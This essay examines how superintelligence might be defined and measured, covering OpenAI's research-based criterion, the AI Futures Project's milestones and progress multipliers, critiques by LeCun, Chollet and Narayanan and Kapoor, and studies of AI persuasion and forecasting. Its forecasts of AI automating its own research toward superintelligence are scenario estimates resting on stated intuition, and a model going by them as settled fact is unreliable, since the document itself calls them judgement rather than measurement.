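A real job also determines how much each skill counts. If a system reads research papers superbly but can't tell which small experiments will still work in a large training run, it will waste much of the laboratory's budget, and the laboratory's results will suffer. Nobody has to decide whether reading papers and judging experiments are one domain or two. The laboratory also has good reason not to trust an impressive demonstration, because it will fall behind its competitors if it lets a system choose its experiments and the system chooses worse than its staff.

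The criterion also tests for an ability that could lead to others sooner, since a system good at AI research may produce successors that outperform people in fields it knew little about. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) expect AI doing AI research to determine the pace of progress within the next few years. They think AI systems working with OpenAI's researchers may be doing a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028.

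Pachocki expects sudden progress by analogy with mathematics, where one upgraded model began producing major results. He thinks something similar could happen as soon as 2027 in research on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text. He points out that researchers in the field have often missed simple insights for years, and a system might find them. He recognises that the analogy is imperfect because deep learning relies more on experiments. These require training runs, which take time and money.

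If the argument is right, the criterion gives an earlier warning than a broad definition. A system that chose experiments better than OpenAI's staff would meet the research half of the criterion while people still outperformed it at many other things, so people would have some time to respond. How much time depends on how readily the gains spread to other fields. Altman said in the August interview that big advances in much of science will need new instruments and experiments, which take time however clever the system is.

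A threshold based on a named team shifts whenever the team changes. If half of OpenAI's senior researchers resigned, the threshold would drop even though no AI system had improved. A usable version would have to name the team and the date. OpenAI might also never let a system show that it qualifies. Altman and Pachocki want people to keep setting direction and deciding what is worth doing, but the August criterion would hand those decisions to the system.

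### Splitting the computing budget

A laboratory could test the research half of the criterion by splitting part of its computing budget between an AI system and its own researchers, then seeing which achieved more with its share. Testing whether the system could run the company is a separate and harder problem.

Suppose the laboratory lists 64 research projects, such as cleaning up the training data or making a model use less memory. Each gets the same computing power and number of engineers. The AI system chooses the experiments for 32 projects picked at random, and human researchers choose them for the other 32. Without random assignment, managers might give the AI system the easy projects, or the ones they had already given up on.

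Both sides start with the same code and the same records of earlier experiments. The engineers carry out whatever experiments they receive, ideally without knowing who chose them. Somebody has to be able to stop a dangerous experiment from either side, but the laboratory should record every veto, because frequent vetoes would mean that people were partly choosing the AI system's experiments.

Before work starts, the laboratory also sets a deadline and chooses a measure of success, such as how much each project's result reduces the computing power needed to train a standard model to a given level of performance. If the laboratory chose the measure afterwards, it could pick one that gave the answer it wanted.

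It would then compare the average reduction on each side. With $n$ projects on each side, and results that vary from project to project with a standard deviation of $s$, the uncertainty in the difference between the averages is roughly

$$\text{standard error}=s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}.$$

Suppose the AI system's projects cut the computing power by 10% on average and the researchers' projects by 5%, with a standard deviation of ten percentage points in both groups. With 32 projects each, the standard error of the difference is 2.5 points. The five-point lead is twice that, which is about the threshold researchers usually use to rule out chance. With ten projects each, the standard error is about 4.5 points, and the same lead could easily be due to chance.

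### What could spoil the comparison

The calculation favours a large number of small projects, but the most important decisions at a leading laboratory may concern a few very large training runs. Nobody can run 32 of those for each side, and an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. With small projects, neither side decides which problems to fund, an important decision that the laboratory has already made. Altman's comparison was also with the whole research team, and 32 small groups of researchers, kept apart so that their results are independent, would be a weaker opponent.

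Alternatively, each side could get half the budget and complete freedom. This comparison would be much closer to what Altman described, but it would produce only one result per side, so a single lucky idea could decide it.

Ideas will also leak between the two sides, because colleagues talk and share code. Suppose the AI system's ideas are worth six points of improvement and the researchers' ideas are worth four. If each side copies half the value of the other's ideas, the AI side ends up with eight points and the human side with seven, so copying halves the lead from two points to one. A tie might therefore mean only that the two sides shared all their ideas. A clear win for the AI system despite such leaks would be more convincing, because copying tends to shrink a lead. Separate staff and code would reduce the problem, but the laboratory would have to leave good ideas unused on one side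 until the test ended.

The researchers' own use of AI is harder to deal with. If the laboratory forbids it, the AI system is compared with a team working in a way its members may have abandoned. If the researchers may use AI to write code but not to choose experiments, the rule is hard to enforce, because one private question to a chatbot would break it. If they may use the system they are competing against, they can tie with it by accepting all its suggestions, and the test measures whether human judgement adds anything. OpenAI's April 2026 definition suggests letting them use AI but doesn't specify which AI.

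People can also help the AI system. An engineer may quietly fix a badly designed experiment that the system chose, and the system then gets credit for the engineer's judgement. Hiding who chose each experiment doesn't prevent this, but it should at least make the engineers equally helpful to both sides.

The length of the test also affects the result. Pachocki attributes OpenAI's rapid progress on perplexity in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and in smaller part to automation, though he says AI has made meaningful design contributions to the newest models. A six-month test would miss the benefit of an idea that pays off in three years, so it favours whichever side is better at quick improvements. A three-year test would better account for slow ideas, but the AI system that started it would be badly out of date by the end. If the laboratory upgraded the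 system during the test, it would learn whether letting AI choose is a good policy, but not which system was responsible for the result.

### Agreeing on the outcome

Even a flawless experiment wouldn't settle the matter if people disagreed about what counts as better research. Perplexity is an obvious candidate for the measure, since Pachocki says OpenAI has relied on it for years. The company reports its logarithm, which is the average

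$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i,$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in a text that the model hasn't seen, and $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower $L$ means better predictions. On OpenAI's main test text, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began producing major mathematical results scored about 0.76. If the company uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct token rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the mathematical model.

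Pachocki names several weaknesses of the measure. Laboratories use different data, so their scores are hard to compare, but this hardly matters when both sides work in one laboratory and use the same test text. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, so it is hard to say how much an improvement near that limit is worth. OpenAI's main test text is its own internal code, which the company's researchers and AI systems could both have read, so a fair test would need text that neither side had seen.

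A more serious problem is that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through intermediate steps before it answers, makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although they are almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from reasoning and other work after pretraining. If the test had used perplexity during those years, a side that invented reasoning models would have got almost no credit for it.

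The laboratory could instead train a model with each side's methods and compare what the two models can do. The evaluation group METR estimates how long a programming task a model can complete, measured by the time the task takes a human. But Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. A measurement this uncertain would probably miss a 20% difference between the two models. Lee also notes that such tests use well-defined tasks with answers that are easy to check, whereas people may disagree about whether real work was done well.

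The laboratory could require the AI system to win on both perplexity and practical tasks. This would exclude a system that had only become better at predicting text, but it would also exclude one that found the next equivalent of chain-of-thought reasoning, because that discovery would not improve perplexity. Requiring a win on either measure would admit both systems.

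## Milestones from automated coding to superintelligence

An AI system could choose experiments better than OpenAI's whole research team and still be very bad at diplomacy. Giving each stage of capability its own name and threshold avoids having to argue over whether such a system is superintelligent. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, has defined these stages in unusual detail, starting with the automation of coding, continuing through AI research, and ending with superiority at nearly everything.

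The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates its own research and has a superintelligence by December 2027. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defines the four milestones used in the scenario: the superhuman coder, the superhuman AI researcher, the superintelligent AI researcher and artificial superintelligence. The group's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) revises all four and adds a fifth.

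### What each milestone requires

Kokotajlo and Lifland define a superhuman coder as an AI that matches the best human programmer at the coding that AI research requires, works faster, and costs so little that a company can run many copies at once. The company must be able to run 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers on 5% of its computing budget. Each agent must finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's top coder. The definition doesn't require the AI to decide which experiments are worth coding.

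A superhuman AI researcher meets the same numerical thresholds for the best researcher's entire job, including that decision. This is a much higher standard than Altman's, which requires only better research than OpenAI's team does. A workforce 30 times as large as that team, with every member as good as the team's best researcher and 30 times as fast, should easily outperform the team.

A superintelligent AI researcher is "vastly better than the best human researcher at AI research", and an ASI is "much better than the best human at every cognitive task".

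| Milestone | April 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder, later automated coder | 30 times as many agents as researchers, each 30 times as fast as the top coder, on 5% of computing power | Does the work of the entire human coding staff, on 5% of computing power |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The same numbers for the best researcher's whole job | Research judgement as good as if every human researcher matched the best one, on 1% of computing power, plus automated coding |
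| Superintelligent AI researcher | Twice as far above the best researcher as the best is above the company's median, with the same speed and copies | The same twofold gap, on the later researcher's budget |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | No such milestone | Equal to top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| ASI | The twofold gap at every cognitive task | The twofold gap at virtually all cognitive tasks |

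The later definitions are mostly easier to meet, because they no longer require 30-fold speed or 30-fold copies. The term "superhuman AI researcher" now refers to a weaker system, so forecasts from before and after the change aren't directly comparable.

TED-AI is a milestone between a brilliant AI researcher and an ASI. The AI Futures Project imagines dropping the system into the present day with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. It qualifies if it can then fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States, though it only has to be able to do any 10% of them at once, using half the country's AI computing power. This is one of the few definitions that put a number on "virtually all". The present-day setting also keeps the human standard from rising, much as the 2010 cut-off does in Google DeepMind's definition.

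### Twice the gap between the median and the best

Bostrom's "greatly exceeds" gives no size for the margin. The AI Futures Project takes the size from the differences among people: the AI must be twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median one. If $M$ is the median score and $B$ the best, the threshold is

$$T=B+2(B-M).$$

On an invented scale where the median professional scores 50 and the best scores 80, the gap is 30, so the threshold is 80 + (2 × 30) = 140. A system that scores 85 beats every human but is 55 points short of the threshold.

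If the scale is an exam marked out of 100, no system can score 140, and even a perfect score would be only 20 points above the best human's. Missing the threshold doesn't show whether the exam is too easy to reveal a larger gap or the task itself has a limit, as noughts and crosses does, beyond which no one can improve.

The rule also fails if the scale only ranks people. In that case, 80 means only "better than 50", so any relabelling that preserves the order is equally good. Squaring the scores turns 50 and 80 into 2,500 and 6,400, and the threshold becomes 14,200, which is about 119 on the original scale. Taking logarithms makes the rule depend on ratios. The best professional scores 1.6 times the median, so the threshold becomes 80 × 1.6², or about 205 on the original scale. The same system, with an original score of 150, would pass on the original and squared scales but fail on the logarithmic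 one.

For AI researchers, Kokotajlo and Lifland used the logarithm of the value of a researcher's labour, because they thought this best fitted how researchers' abilities vary. The December 2025 version measures the gap in standard deviations instead. To do this, one imagines drawing infinitely many researchers from the process that produced the real ones, for example by sampling parallel Earths, and converts the AI's percentile among them into a position on a normal curve.

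This solves the relabelling problem, since a percentile depends only on order, but it requires knowledge that nobody has. If the best researcher is at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, the AI has to be about 9.3 standard deviations above it. On a normal curve, roughly one person in $10^{20}$ would be that good, and far fewer people than that have ever lived. Any claim that a system had passed would rest on an assumption about the curve's shape in a range where there are no people to check it against. The ceiling problem also remains, although a definition that covers 95% of jobs can leave some tasks out.

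For ASI, the AI Futures Project adjusts the median as well, because professions differ in size and selectivity, and the same rule could be far more demanding in one than in another. It defines the median professional as the median of everyone who took the SAT, the American university entrance test, if all of them had trained for the job, which is another experiment nobody has run.

### The progress multiplier

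Each milestone in the April 2025 forecast has a "progress multiplier", which is how many times faster AI software improves with AI's help than without it. If one week of research with AI achieves as much as five weeks without AI, the multiplier is 5. Computing power may not increase much in either case, so progress from bigger data centres doesn't count.

The human side of the comparison is a fixed projection of OpenBrain's workforce. Otherwise, a company could raise its multiplier by firing researchers, because that would slow the research it could do without AI.

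| Milestone | Multiplier | Human-only time to the next milestone | Projected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no gap at all | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | November 2027 |
| ASI | 2,000 | | April 2028 |

Four years of human work would take about ten months at a multiplier of 5 and two months at 25. The multiplier rises during the work, and the simulation gave a median of just under four months. The 95 years of human work before ASI shrink to a median of about two months. The ranges around these medians are enormous. Even with the superhuman coder's date taken as given, the 80% interval for ASI runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

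Kokotajlo and Lifland got the figure of 5 by listing what cheap, fast coding would change. They thought coding might become 100 times faster, but researchers would still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next. Concentrating computing power on the most promising project might make research 1.5 to 3 times faster. Running smaller experiments and catching bugs early might each multiply the speed by another 1.2 to 2. More elaborate experiments would help a little, but a workforce of near-identical copies would share blind spots. The combined estimate was 5.8, and they settled on 5.

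The same method gave 417 for the superhuman AI researcher, but they set this aside because it felt too high and preferred two other estimates. For one, they guessed from informal polls that frontier researchers with a tenth of their current computing power would work at 40% of their current speed. Extrapolating to a thirtieth of the computing power gave 22%, so researchers working 30 times as fast would make progress about seven times as fast. (The formula in their footnote actually gives 26%, or nearly eight times.) They multiplied by 3 for the extra workers and by 2.5 for making everyone as good as the best, then applied a discount for lack of diversity to get 26.

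The other estimate started from the answers of five current or former employees of AI companies, who had considered a similar scenario in 2024. Their answers averaged about 5. Doubling this to isolate software progress, then multiplying by the same 2.5, gave 24. The agreement between the two results is weaker evidence than it seems, because both rely on the factor of 2.5, which comes from one survey of eight friends who work or have worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If that factor is wrong, both estimates are wrong by the same proportion.

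The higher multipliers depend even more on that survey. Its median answer was that research would go 3.25 times as fast with the best researchers' skill at choosing experiments as with the median researchers' skill. Two such jumps give a factor of about 10, which raises the multiplier from 25 to 250. A similar calculation for ASI suggested a further factor of about 18, which was reduced to 8 to allow for diminishing returns.

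In a December 2025 disclaimer, Kokotajlo and Lifland concede that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement, and argue that there isn't enough evidence to do without it. That is a fair defence of making the estimate, but 250 and 2,000 are still not measurements, and neither should be used to decide whether a real system has reached a milestone.

The later model calculates the speed-up from coding labour, research judgement and computing power for experiments, rather than assigning a number to each milestone. In the 2025 forecast, each doubling of the speed-up took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the later model, with Lifland's median settings and only research judgement improving, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. Getting from automated research to ASI therefore takes longer, although in 38% of simulations each doubling is still faster than the last.

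### Do the milestones come in this order?

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, writing for the research group Epoch AI, argued that AI research takes such a broad set of abilities that AI might automate it after most other work. If so, the milestones are in the wrong order, and a superhuman AI researcher would arrive too late to serve as a warning. Kokotajlo and Lifland agree about the breadth, but expect research to be automated early anyway, because companies have strong reasons to automate it, data is easy to get and the work is mostly cognitive. They also point out that coding was already among the jobs most open to automation. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) supports them on coding, reporting faster progress than the group had expected. Choosing experiments is a different skill, so this is weaker evidence about research as a whole. The final step, to superintelligence,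 also assumes that much of a system's skill at AI research carries over to other fields.

Another objection applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about the limits of speeding up one part of a process. If researchers spend 10% of their time on something AI can't speed up, research can't go more than ten times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that AI can improve the choice of experiments as well as the speed of running them. A laboratory that picks far better experiments will learn more from the same number of them.

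The reply's logic holds, but it depends almost entirely on how much better than the best human a system could be at choosing experiments. It argues that the factor could be 1,000 or more, because the best researchers are well ahead of the median with no sign of levelling off, and because human brains are unlikely to be near the limit of intelligence. The second reason persuades me that there is some room for improvement beyond the best humans, but neither reason establishes whether the factor is 3 or 1,000.

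Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* objects to the end of the scenario, where research runs 2,500 times faster than it would without AI, or about a decade's progress every day or so. It also argues that the scenario says too little about what AI research involves to show which abilities a system would need to speed it up. This matters for the definitions, since "the best researcher's job" is only as clear as the list of things researchers do. Kokotajlo and Lifland say the story would go much the same if the multiplier levelled off at 1,000. They also admit a conceptual problem with the multiplier, since it is infinite for any discoveries an ASI might make that humans alone never would.

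### Recognising an automated coder

The group's 2026 updates describe the automated coder as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. One reader objected that no company faces this choice, and that either option might ruin it. The definition could also be met whether firing the engineers would be a catastrophe, a mild inconvenience or something in between. Someone replying for the group in the AI Futures Project's comments section acknowledged these weaknesses and asked, "got a better idea?" Another reader suggested comparing what a company spends on AI with its payroll. That would at least be observable, though it would also change with the price of computing power.

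The AI Futures Project now prefers to track coding uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up a company's software engineers. According to the group, Kokotajlo estimated in August 2026 that the current uplift was 2 and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. He expected the uplift minus 1 to double every five months. That quantity would grow from 1 to 19 in about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, reaching the threshold around May 2028. The group's full model uses a threshold of 32, which adds less than four months.

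A commenter rightly questioned whether any speed-up, however large, shows that humans are dispensable. If AI does 95% of the coding instantly and people still have to do the other 5%, the work goes 20 times faster but would stop without them. The full model includes the assumption that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task, which avoids this problem. An examiner would have to test that assumption separately by removing the humans.

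Kokotajlo and Lifland disagree about what would satisfy their own definition. In April 2026, Kokotajlo thought an automated coder needed to complete tasks that take a skilled human one year, with an 80% success rate. Lifland's figure was 125 years. Lifland attributes the difference to how reliable the system has to be, how long the relevant tasks are, and how to count the hours when many people work in parallel. Replacing Kokotajlo's figure with Lifland's moves the model's date from October 2028 to December 2029.

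### How far apart the dates are

When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's median date for a superhuman coder was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030, both later than the scenario's date of March 2027. By the end of 2025, their medians for the automated coder, an easier milestone, were late 2029 and early 2032. In April 2026 they moved these up to mid-2028 and mid-2030. In August they moved their dates slightly earlier and estimated that events were moving at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

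Kokotajlo's forecasts can be lined up by milestone:

| Milestone | Median date | When he gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Mid-2028 | April 2026 |
| Full automation of AI research | End of 2028 | July 2026 |
| TED-AI | By early 2029 | August 2026 |
| ASI | About mid-2029 | April 2026 |

The July figure comes from an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise. The TED-AI date is approximate because a commenter on the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) described it as less than two and a half years away. The ASI date in the table is Kokotajlo's date for the automated coder plus the one-year gap that the model produced with his settings. That gap grows to 1.75 years if Lifland's value is used for just one setting, how quickly AI improves at research judgement.

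In December 2025, Lifland gave a 30% chance that ASI would arrive within a year of the automated coder and a 60% chance that it would arrive within three years. If coding were fully automated in mid-2030, his median date, these odds would imply a 40% chance that ASI arrived after mid-2033. He therefore thinks an automated coder is as likely as not by mid-2030, but superintelligence is much less likely by then. A headline that called both "superintelligence" would make his forecasts look contradictory.

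An early date for one milestone also does not imply an early date for the next. A commenter on the forum copy of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) expected the automated coder sooner than Lifland did, but TED-AI later. The chart on the AI Futures Project's home page shows when its members expect AI to fully automate software engineering, so reading it as a forecast of superintelligence gives a date that is too early.

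Since August 2026, all these forecasts have assumed that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervening to slow it. The group would like governments to intervene. In its scenario *AI 2040*, the United States and China agree to pause at TED-AI in the mid-2030s, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Without the pause, it would have arrived in 2030, according to the AI Futures Project's announcement. The pause depends on someone being able to recognise TED-AI when it appears and distinguish it from the system that comes next.

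## The case against the term

Distinguishing TED-AI from its successor only makes sense if one system can be more intelligent than another in all areas. Several researchers deny that this is possible, or think the comparison misses what matters. Some of their objections are hard to reconcile with each other.

### Humans as specialists

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder, Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv argue that generality is the wrong goal because even humans don't have it. They describe people as specialists in whatever mattered for survival. In their view, Magnus Carlsen seems brilliant at chess only because other people are so bad at it, and it isn't hard to write a program that plays much better than he does.

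Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objects that the human brain is general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

They propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" (SAI) as a better goal. An SAI can learn to outdo humans at any task humans can do, and can learn useful tasks that humans can't do. It doesn't need to have learned them all yet. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills, because nobody could test an endless list of skills one by one. They don't specify what makes a task useful.

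Speed alone wouldn't identify an SAI, though. Suppose one system overtakes the best humans within a week on 60 of 100 new tasks, but never on the other 40. Another takes a month per task and overtakes them on all 100. Only the second fits the definition, even though the first learned 60 of the tasks faster. An examiner also needs human scores to know when a system has overtaken people, although Goldfeder and colleagues don't want to anchor benchmarks to human performance. "Any task humans can do" is even broader than Bostrom's "virtually all domains", so the new term doesn't avoid the problem of breadth.

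Their case rests partly on the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method works best for every problem. Suppose a program sees the first two digits of a three-digit string of 0s and 1s and has to guess the third. Across all eight possible strings, every guessing rule is right half the time. But if the strings that actually occur tend to repeat a digit, a rule that looks for repetition will beat the others. *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, a forum post about an earlier use of the theorem, similarly argues that a superintelligence only has to outperform humans in this universe, not a purely random one.

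Their better argument is that resources are limited. A system that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry has to divide its capacity between the two tasks, so it will probably predict structures worse than a specialist. But definitions of superintelligence compare a system with humans, not with the best specialised machine. A generalist could be worse than AlphaFold at predicting protein structures and worse than a chess program at chess, and still beat every human at both.

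### Intelligence without a scale

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, attacked the idea of general intelligence in his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. In the summary that Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet describes the brain as one part of a system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He thinks the environment is currently the bottleneck. On this view, a better brain with the same laboratory and colleagues might achieve little more.

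In 2019 Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, allowing for its built-in knowledge, its experience and how far the new tasks differ from what it has practised. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at chess, one after a thousand games and the other after a million. The first is more intelligent by Chollet's definition, although under Bostrom's definition, which is based on performance, they would be equal at chess.

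Efficiency of this kind has a limit, because no learner can extract more from its experience than the experience contains. In a later post, which Towell quotes in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Chollet compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder. Once the ball is nearly spherical, he says, further improvement is marginal, so talk of a future AI with an IQ of 10,000 is a mistake. Towell agrees that intelligence isn't like height, but thinks the rest of the post is mostly wrong.

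Another objection is that nobody has shown intelligence to be a quantity. *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* (Brock, 2026) draws on the psychologist Joel Michell, who argued that amounts of a real quantity must add up, as lengths do. IQ only locates a person relative to the average of a group, so a score of 140 doesn't mean twice the intelligence of a score of 70. Brock compares IQ to the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by which one scratches which. The steps on that scale are unequal. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard. The writer Kevin Kelly goes further and concludes that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has more than one dimension.

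That doesn't follow. A system can beat people at one task after another without any single scale of intelligence. If $a_i$ is the system's score on task $i$ and $h_i$ is the best human score, then

$$a_i>h_i\ \text{ for every task } i\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \sum_i w_i a_i>\sum_i w_i h_i$$

for any positive weights $w_i$. People can disagree completely about which tasks matter most and still agree that the system is ahead. The ranking in the Legg–Hutter toy case reversed only because each agent won somewhere.

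The qualifier "virtually" weakens this reply. If a system outperforms people on 99 tasks out of 100, somebody who puts nearly all the weight on the last one can still rank people higher. The size of the lead is also a problem, as it was for the AI Futures Project's twofold gap, because a ranking alone can't show that a system "greatly exceeds" people. Hours, money and error rates can, so it makes more sense to say that a system finds a bug in a tenth of the time, or makes half as many wrong diagnoses, than to say that it is ten times as intelligent.

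Chollet's limit is compatible with superintelligence too. Even if there is a most efficient way to learn, people may be far from it. If they are near it, a system that learned no more efficiently could still become more skilled by practising far more. His claim about the environment applies mainly to how fast a system could improve itself, which was the subject of his essay.

### Power instead of intelligence

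Like Chollet, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor look beyond the brain. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that discussions of AI's effects should be about power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern humans differ little in biology from their distant ancestors but have far more power because of their knowledge and tools. In that sense, people today are already "superintelligent" compared with people before technology.

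AI is one of those tools, so they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with its help. They accept that AI's abilities may grow indefinitely, but think people can prevent capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside it, so it couldn't remove them by improving its own design. For example, a hospital can refuse to let a system prescribe drugs, however good its diagnoses become.

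In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project disputes the thesis that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible", which it attributes to *AI as Normal Technology*. The claim that the term is meaningless and the claim that superintelligence is impossible need separate answers.

The term "superintelligence" would be meaningless if the people being compared with a machine could always use its abilities. But Narayanan and Kapoor concede that in chess a person working with a program can hardly do better than defer to it. If this happened in nearly every field, it would be natural to say that AI had surpassed people, regardless of who held power. The disagreement is therefore about how many fields are like chess. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such fields to remain rare, because chess rewards very fast calculation and most work doesn't. Where speed is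 essential, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automatic tools and keep overall control.

Superintelligence would be close to impossible if people were already near the limit of what is achievable. Narayanan and Kapoor think people are near that limit in many areas. For example, they predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

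### Persuasion and forecasting

The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and other universities. Members of the public rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. The researchers compared each change of opinion with the change after a chat about a non-political topic.

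The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, got paid to research them and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them spent about eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place, and then tried again.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
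|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

No individual human persuader had an estimated effect above the AI's average. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% for the different groups of human persuaders. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

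These results count heavily against the view that skilled people are already near the limit of persuasion, at least in text. They don't refute the narrower prediction about self-interest, because changing one's mind about a policy requires no personal sacrifice. Narayanan and Kapoor had also discounted an earlier test in which people gave up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate willingly. A better test would give participants money and see whether a persuader could get them to give it to a stranger for no good reason. A test using people's own savings would be more realistic, but no ethics board is likely to approve it.

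Forecasting is easier to test, because events eventually show who was right. Tournaments often score a forecast by its squared error. If an event has a true probability of $p$ and someone forecasts $q$, the expected error is

$$p(1-p)+(q-p)^2.$$

Suppose the true probability of an event is 70%. Someone who says 60% has an expected squared error of 0.21 + 0.01 = 0.22. The 0.21 comes from chance, and no forecaster can remove it, so even a perfect forecaster would reduce the error by only about 5%. For someone who says 40%, the error is 0.21 + 0.09 = 0.30, and a perfect forecaster would reduce it by 30%. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that trained people are usually close to the true probability, as in the first case.

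Nobody can observe the true probability of an election result, so the way to show that forecasting has room for improvement is to beat the best humans over many questions. An AI system from the start-up Mantic finished eighth in the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting tournament. Some people still did better, which fits the prediction, but the result is weak evidence about later systems. A fair test would also need teams of trained forecasters, who should be harder to beat than individuals.

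Even a clear win for AI might not settle the matter. Narayanan and Kapoor say it is unclear how much to allow for well-known human weaknesses such as poor calibration, which means that events someone calls 70% likely don't happen about 70% of the time. If an AI won only because it was better calibrated, it would have beaten people at forecasting in the ordinary sense, but Narayanan and Kapoor could still call the difference minor.

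### Ordinary intelligence with better equipment

Some critics accept that machines may outperform people at nearly everything but deny that this would be a higher form of intelligence. They argue that the advantages people cite, such as speed, memory, tirelessness and the ability to run many copies that share what they learn, let a system do more of the same kind of thinking.

They think the distinction has practical consequences. If AI thought in ways no human could ever follow, people could do little except hope it was friendly. But if it makes familiar mistakes very quickly and on a huge scale, people can study those mistakes, monitor for them and design safeguards.

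The persuasion experiments give this objection some support. In the first study, elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write replies averaging 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. Hackenburg and colleagues then limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a margin of error of less than two points either way. Most of its advantage therefore seems to have come from delivering more information in the time available. The comparison was still not fully equal, because the AI kept its enormous store of facts.

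But most definitions of superintelligence concern what a system can do, not why it can do it. Two of Bostrom's three forms, speed and collective superintelligence, require little more than faster thinking or more minds working together. A machine that finds a cure in a week outperforms a person who would need fifty years, even if both would reason in the same way.

The objection is stronger against Bostrom's third form, quality superintelligence, because nobody can give people unlimited time and check whether a machine still outperforms them. The source of an advantage also matters when trying to limit it. A cap on speed and message length removed the AI's lead over the debaters, but it would not reduce a lead that came from better judgement.

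### The word as a brand

Companies increasingly use "superintelligence" for products they already sell or hope to sell soon. In July 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that superintelligence was in sight and that the company wanted to give everyone "personal superintelligence". He contrasted this with other companies' focus on productivity and on automating all valuable work. The Hungarian news site 444 noted in *Zuckerberg* (2025) that he didn't explain how superintelligence differed from ordinary AI.

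The "personal" in "personal superintelligence" describes who gets the system and what it is for, not how capable it is. In October 2026 Zuckerberg presented Muse, Meta's family of AI models, as "how we bring personal superintelligence to everyone", according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Warns Of AI Shakeout*. That could mean Muse is already a superintelligence or will become one.

Microsoft defines its "humanist superintelligence" more fully. In the post that introduced it, Suleyman describes very advanced AI that always serves people, stays within limits and tends to focus on particular domains. This is hard to reconcile with his description of superintelligence as going far beyond human performance at all tasks. A system that was superhuman only at medical diagnosis could be humanist superintelligence, but Bostrom would call it domain-specific.

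Both companies use their adjectives to promise that people will benefit, but Microsoft's also restricts the design. A highly autonomous system that pursued its own projects would not fit Suleyman's description, however capable it was. Meta's phrase, as Zuckerberg used it, sets no such limit.

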